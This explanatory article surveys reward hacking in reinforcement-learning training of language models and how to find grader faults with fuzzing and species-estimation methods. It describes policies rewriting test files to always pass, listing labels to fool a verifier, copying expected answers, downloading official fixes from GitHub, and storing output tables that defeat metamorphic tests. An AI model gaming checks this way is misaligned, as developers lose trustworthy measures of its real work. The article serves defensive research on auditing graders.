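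So the faults found beforehand were the ones the policy triggered, but the policy didn't learn to trigger them more often. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, though for one of them the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the original tests rewarded.

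The training algorithm helps explain this. Zhang used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model writes eight programs, of which three are correct, one is a false positive and four fail. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. Training therefore reinforces the false positive as strongly as it does each correct program.

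If a false positive is the only program that passes, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the false positive's advantage is about 2.6. False positives are therefore most dangerous when the policy can't yet solve the task. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were false positives.

Even so, exploitation didn't grow, perhaps because the mistakes were hard to reuse. On the task that most persistently rewarded wrong code, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Unlike a trick that earns a reward on every task, a bug in one program doesn't help with the next task.

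### A trick that works on every task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied such a trick. Their tasks describe several trains and label each eastbound or westbound. The policy must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The faulty verifier checks only whether the rule gives these trains the right labels, so a policy can pass by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on.

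The repaired verifier renames all the trains and cars, then applies the same submission. A real rule still works because the red car is still red, but a list fails because there is no longer a "train 0". This is a metamorphic test built into the grader. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as one from GPT-5 that classified a train as eastbound if it had any of several cars listed by name.

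Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the faulty verifier and one with the repaired verifier. In the run with the faulty verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the faulty verifier's score kept rising while the repaired one's leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the repaired verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

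Helff and colleagues ran each version only once, so the timing may vary, but a developer who had stopped at step 200 would have seen no sign of the problem. Zhang's sampling audit might also have missed it. When they gave 1,000 of these tasks to the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a close relative of the model they trained, it produced no lists that fooled the faulty verifier. A tester would have found the fault by submitting a single list by hand. This is a good reason to fuzz a grader with responses that the policy doesn't write yet, as well as sampling the ones it does.

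### The same fault with different policies

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that the policy matters as much as the grader. In their environment, the policy has to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). One file contains the problem and the answer, another contains the test, and the policy can rewrite both. It can therefore pass by changing the target to an easier one or by making the test always report success. The researchers separately check each answer against the original problem, but training doesn't use that result.

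Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the faulty test, so about 190 (1.2%) were cheats. Two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At the peak they cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses, and their real performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B, which had seen the same cheats, still hardly ever cheated.

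Every run used the same grader, so nobody could have predicted from an audit of the grader alone which runs would fail. The grader's fault also let cheats into the preparatory data and then rewarded them. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from that data for one of the affected models, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. Developers should therefore test a grader before using it to select training data, as well as before using it for rewards.

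The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models some of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed these visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. The models couldn't cheat in the same way as before, so they copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code. Another AI model identified the cheats, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. If the result holds, a fault in one grader can lead a policy to exploit quite different faults in others.

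*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another experiment in the same environment. A policy trained only on the faulty reward quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a learned reward for resembling example solutions kept cheating very low, even though 10% of the examples were cheats.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of verifier errors and find that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A policy may be able to learn a systematic error, because such an error depends on something about the response other than whether it is right or wrong, such as its format or a particular word. A random error depends only on whether the response is right or wrong.

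The effect of random errors depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct response then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.7, which is J. Correct responses still earn more, so the policy should learn the right thing, only more slowly. If J is 0, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, it favors wrong responses.

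Policies can often tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

Verifier errors can do much more damage when the policy can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger. With the trigger "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a sound verifier. With "Certainly" as the opening word, it leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of damage, because the policy didn't learn to use it.

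The damage depended on the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start of training. Suppose ordinary responses earn a reward of 1 60% of the time and responses with the trigger always do. The trigger then adds 0.4 to the average reward. If 5% of the policy's responses contain the trigger at the start, the product is 0.02. If only 0.1% do, it is 0.0004.

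After a fuzzing run, a developer could use this product to decide which faults to repair first. But a fault with a low product isn't necessarily safe to ignore, since Helff and colleagues' policy learned to list labels even though a closely related model never did so in 1,000 tasks.

Gupta and Joshi place Zhang's leaky tests among the errors that a policy can't exploit. That fits the results, but it's partly a judgment made after training. In *Countdown-Code*, the same fault would fall into different categories for different models. A developer who finds a fault before training doesn't yet know its category.

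The most direct evidence that finding and repairing faults helps training comes from the AI judge that Li and colleagues retrained on the results of their search. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives over ten training runs fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found text that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

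### What the audits missed in Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* describes a much larger training run, in which a 120-billion-parameter model learned to work as a team of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. After the pre-launch audits, the developers kept examining records of the agents' work every one to three days, 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time. These checks led to the 305 fixes in 114 repositories.

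These are the main types of fault. A repository can appear in more than one row.

| Type of fault | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer visible to the agents | feedback that lists the hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes and lost sessions | memory limits, stalled servers | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | swapped arguments, wrong reference answers | 34 |
| Honest work blocked or results hidden | a security check that rejects a valid program | 23 |
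| High scores for constant answers | reporting an error for every input | 16 |
| Work passed to another program | a "Rust" server that starts a Python server | 15 |
| Solution left in the environment | the fix is in the project's version history | 14 |
| Badly designed reward | reward that grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Stored answers | a table of outputs for the public test programs | 2 |

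A simple fuzzer could have found some of these faults. In one environment, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest program's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The developers now recommend submitting empty, constant, always-pass and always-fail responses and checking that each scores about zero.

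The most common way to cheat, getting the answer from the grader's feedback, would be harder to find by fuzzing the grader. A grader whose feedback reveals the answer can return the correct verdict on every input and still be useless for training. A tester would have to check the verdicts and also search the feedback, error messages and files for the answer.

Other faults appeared only after a repair. Some coding environments contained the project's full version history, including the official fix. After the developers removed the history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one environment downloaded the fix or the project from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

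In another case, the agents had to write a C compiler. To catch stored answers, the grader also ran a metamorphic test, which used copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the training programs and stored the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. More thorough changes, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table fail on 98.6% of the programs. The original test was valid, but it always made the same kinds of change, so a table that ignored those changes could pass.

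*Avalon-M1* concludes that "the policy is the most thorough auditor". But a miss rate can't be calculated from the number of fixes, because the account doesn't report how many faults the earlier audits caught or whether they involved fuzzing. Many of the fixes were also unrelated to cheating. There was no comparison run without the fixes, so the account can't show how much each fault would have harmed the final model.

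### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Software testers can estimate how likely a fuzzer is to find something new, using a method that Böhme (2018) borrowed from ecology in *STADS*. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest wants to know how many species are missing from the sample. Common species are little help in estimating this number, because almost any sample would include them. Species that appear only once are more informative, because the ecologist could easily have missed them.

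For a fuzzer, each input is an insect and each class of behavior is a species. Let n be the number of inputs and f₁ the number of classes that exactly one input has revealed. Then

chance that the next input reveals a new class ≈ f₁ / n

To apply this to a grader, a tester could group false positives by cause, such as "no final answer marked" or "duplicate field". Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10,000 inputs and found 20 classes of fault, six of which appeared only once. If each input reveals at most one class, the estimate is

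6 / 10,000 = 0.0006

The next input has about a 0.06% chance of revealing a new class, so finding one should take about 1,700 inputs on average.

We can see why this works by imagining that an input picked at random from the 10,000 had come last. It would have revealed a new class only if no other input belonged to its class. That is true of six inputs, so the chance is 6 in 10,000.

The tester can also estimate how many classes remain. Let f₂ be the number of classes seen exactly twice, here three. The number of unseen classes is roughly

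f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 36 / 6 = 6

This makes 26 classes in total, though the true number may be higher. Another of Böhme's formulas predicts about four new classes if the tester runs 10,000 more inputs, so continuing is probably worthwhile.

Böhme tried the method with AFL on a library that reads JPEG images, using paths through the code as the classes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes, so this was a sensible time to stop.

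This has an advantage over neuron coverage as a stopping rule for testing graders, because it can count classes of wrong verdict directly. It still needs an oracle to recognize the wrong verdicts, and someone has to decide which ones share a cause. If the tester divides the classes more finely, more of them will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

The estimate also covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer's grammar produces only small numbers, the estimate could reach zero while the bug Xin found at 10,000 remained.

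### Why the estimate fails during training

The formula assumes that the chance of hitting each class stays about the same. Even an ordinary fuzzer breaks this assumption, because each input it stores makes similar inputs more likely. In Böhme's JPEG test, AFL seemed to be approaching a limit of about 3,000 paths, but just before the six-hour mark it suddenly began finding many more, and it eventually found 5,392. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed estimators to correct for these changing probabilities. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) notes that earlier methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk.

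The problem fades for AFL as new discoveries become rare and the corpus stops changing. A policy under training may never settle, because every rewarded response changes what the policy generates next.

Suppose the 10,000 test inputs were responses from the untrained policy, and 1 in 100,000 of its responses would trigger some undiscovered fault. The test had about a 90% chance of missing this fault. The estimate of 0.0006 could still be accurate, because the fault contributes only 0.00001 to it. If training then samples 100,000 responses, the policy has about a 63% chance of triggering the fault at least once, even if its behavior doesn't change. Once the policy triggers the fault, the reward makes such responses more likely. If their frequency doubles 16 times, they will make up about 66% of the policy's responses. The original estimate was right about the next response from the untrained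 policy, but it didn't account for training making a rare response common.

Repeating the estimate during training helps only partly. Suppose a policy has learned to overwrite the test file and does so in all of the next 10,000 responses. The tester sees one class of fault 10,000 times and no class exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new class is 0 / 10,000 = 0. Testing therefore looks finished while the policy is exploiting the grader on every response. After the developer blocks that exploit, the policy may find another, as the agents in *Avalon-M1* did when they turned from the version history to GitHub. The sample from before the repair can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

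The estimate works better when training doesn't change the policy's mistakes much. In Zhang's experiment, the false positives stayed on mostly the same tasks and accounted for about the same share of the rewards, so samples from the untrained model remained informative. But Zhang knew this only after training the models. To find out during a run, a developer has to keep checking new responses with something more reliable than the grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score beside the training reward. In Helff and colleagues' run, such a comparison revealed the problem at about step 250, while the faulty verifier's score was still rising.
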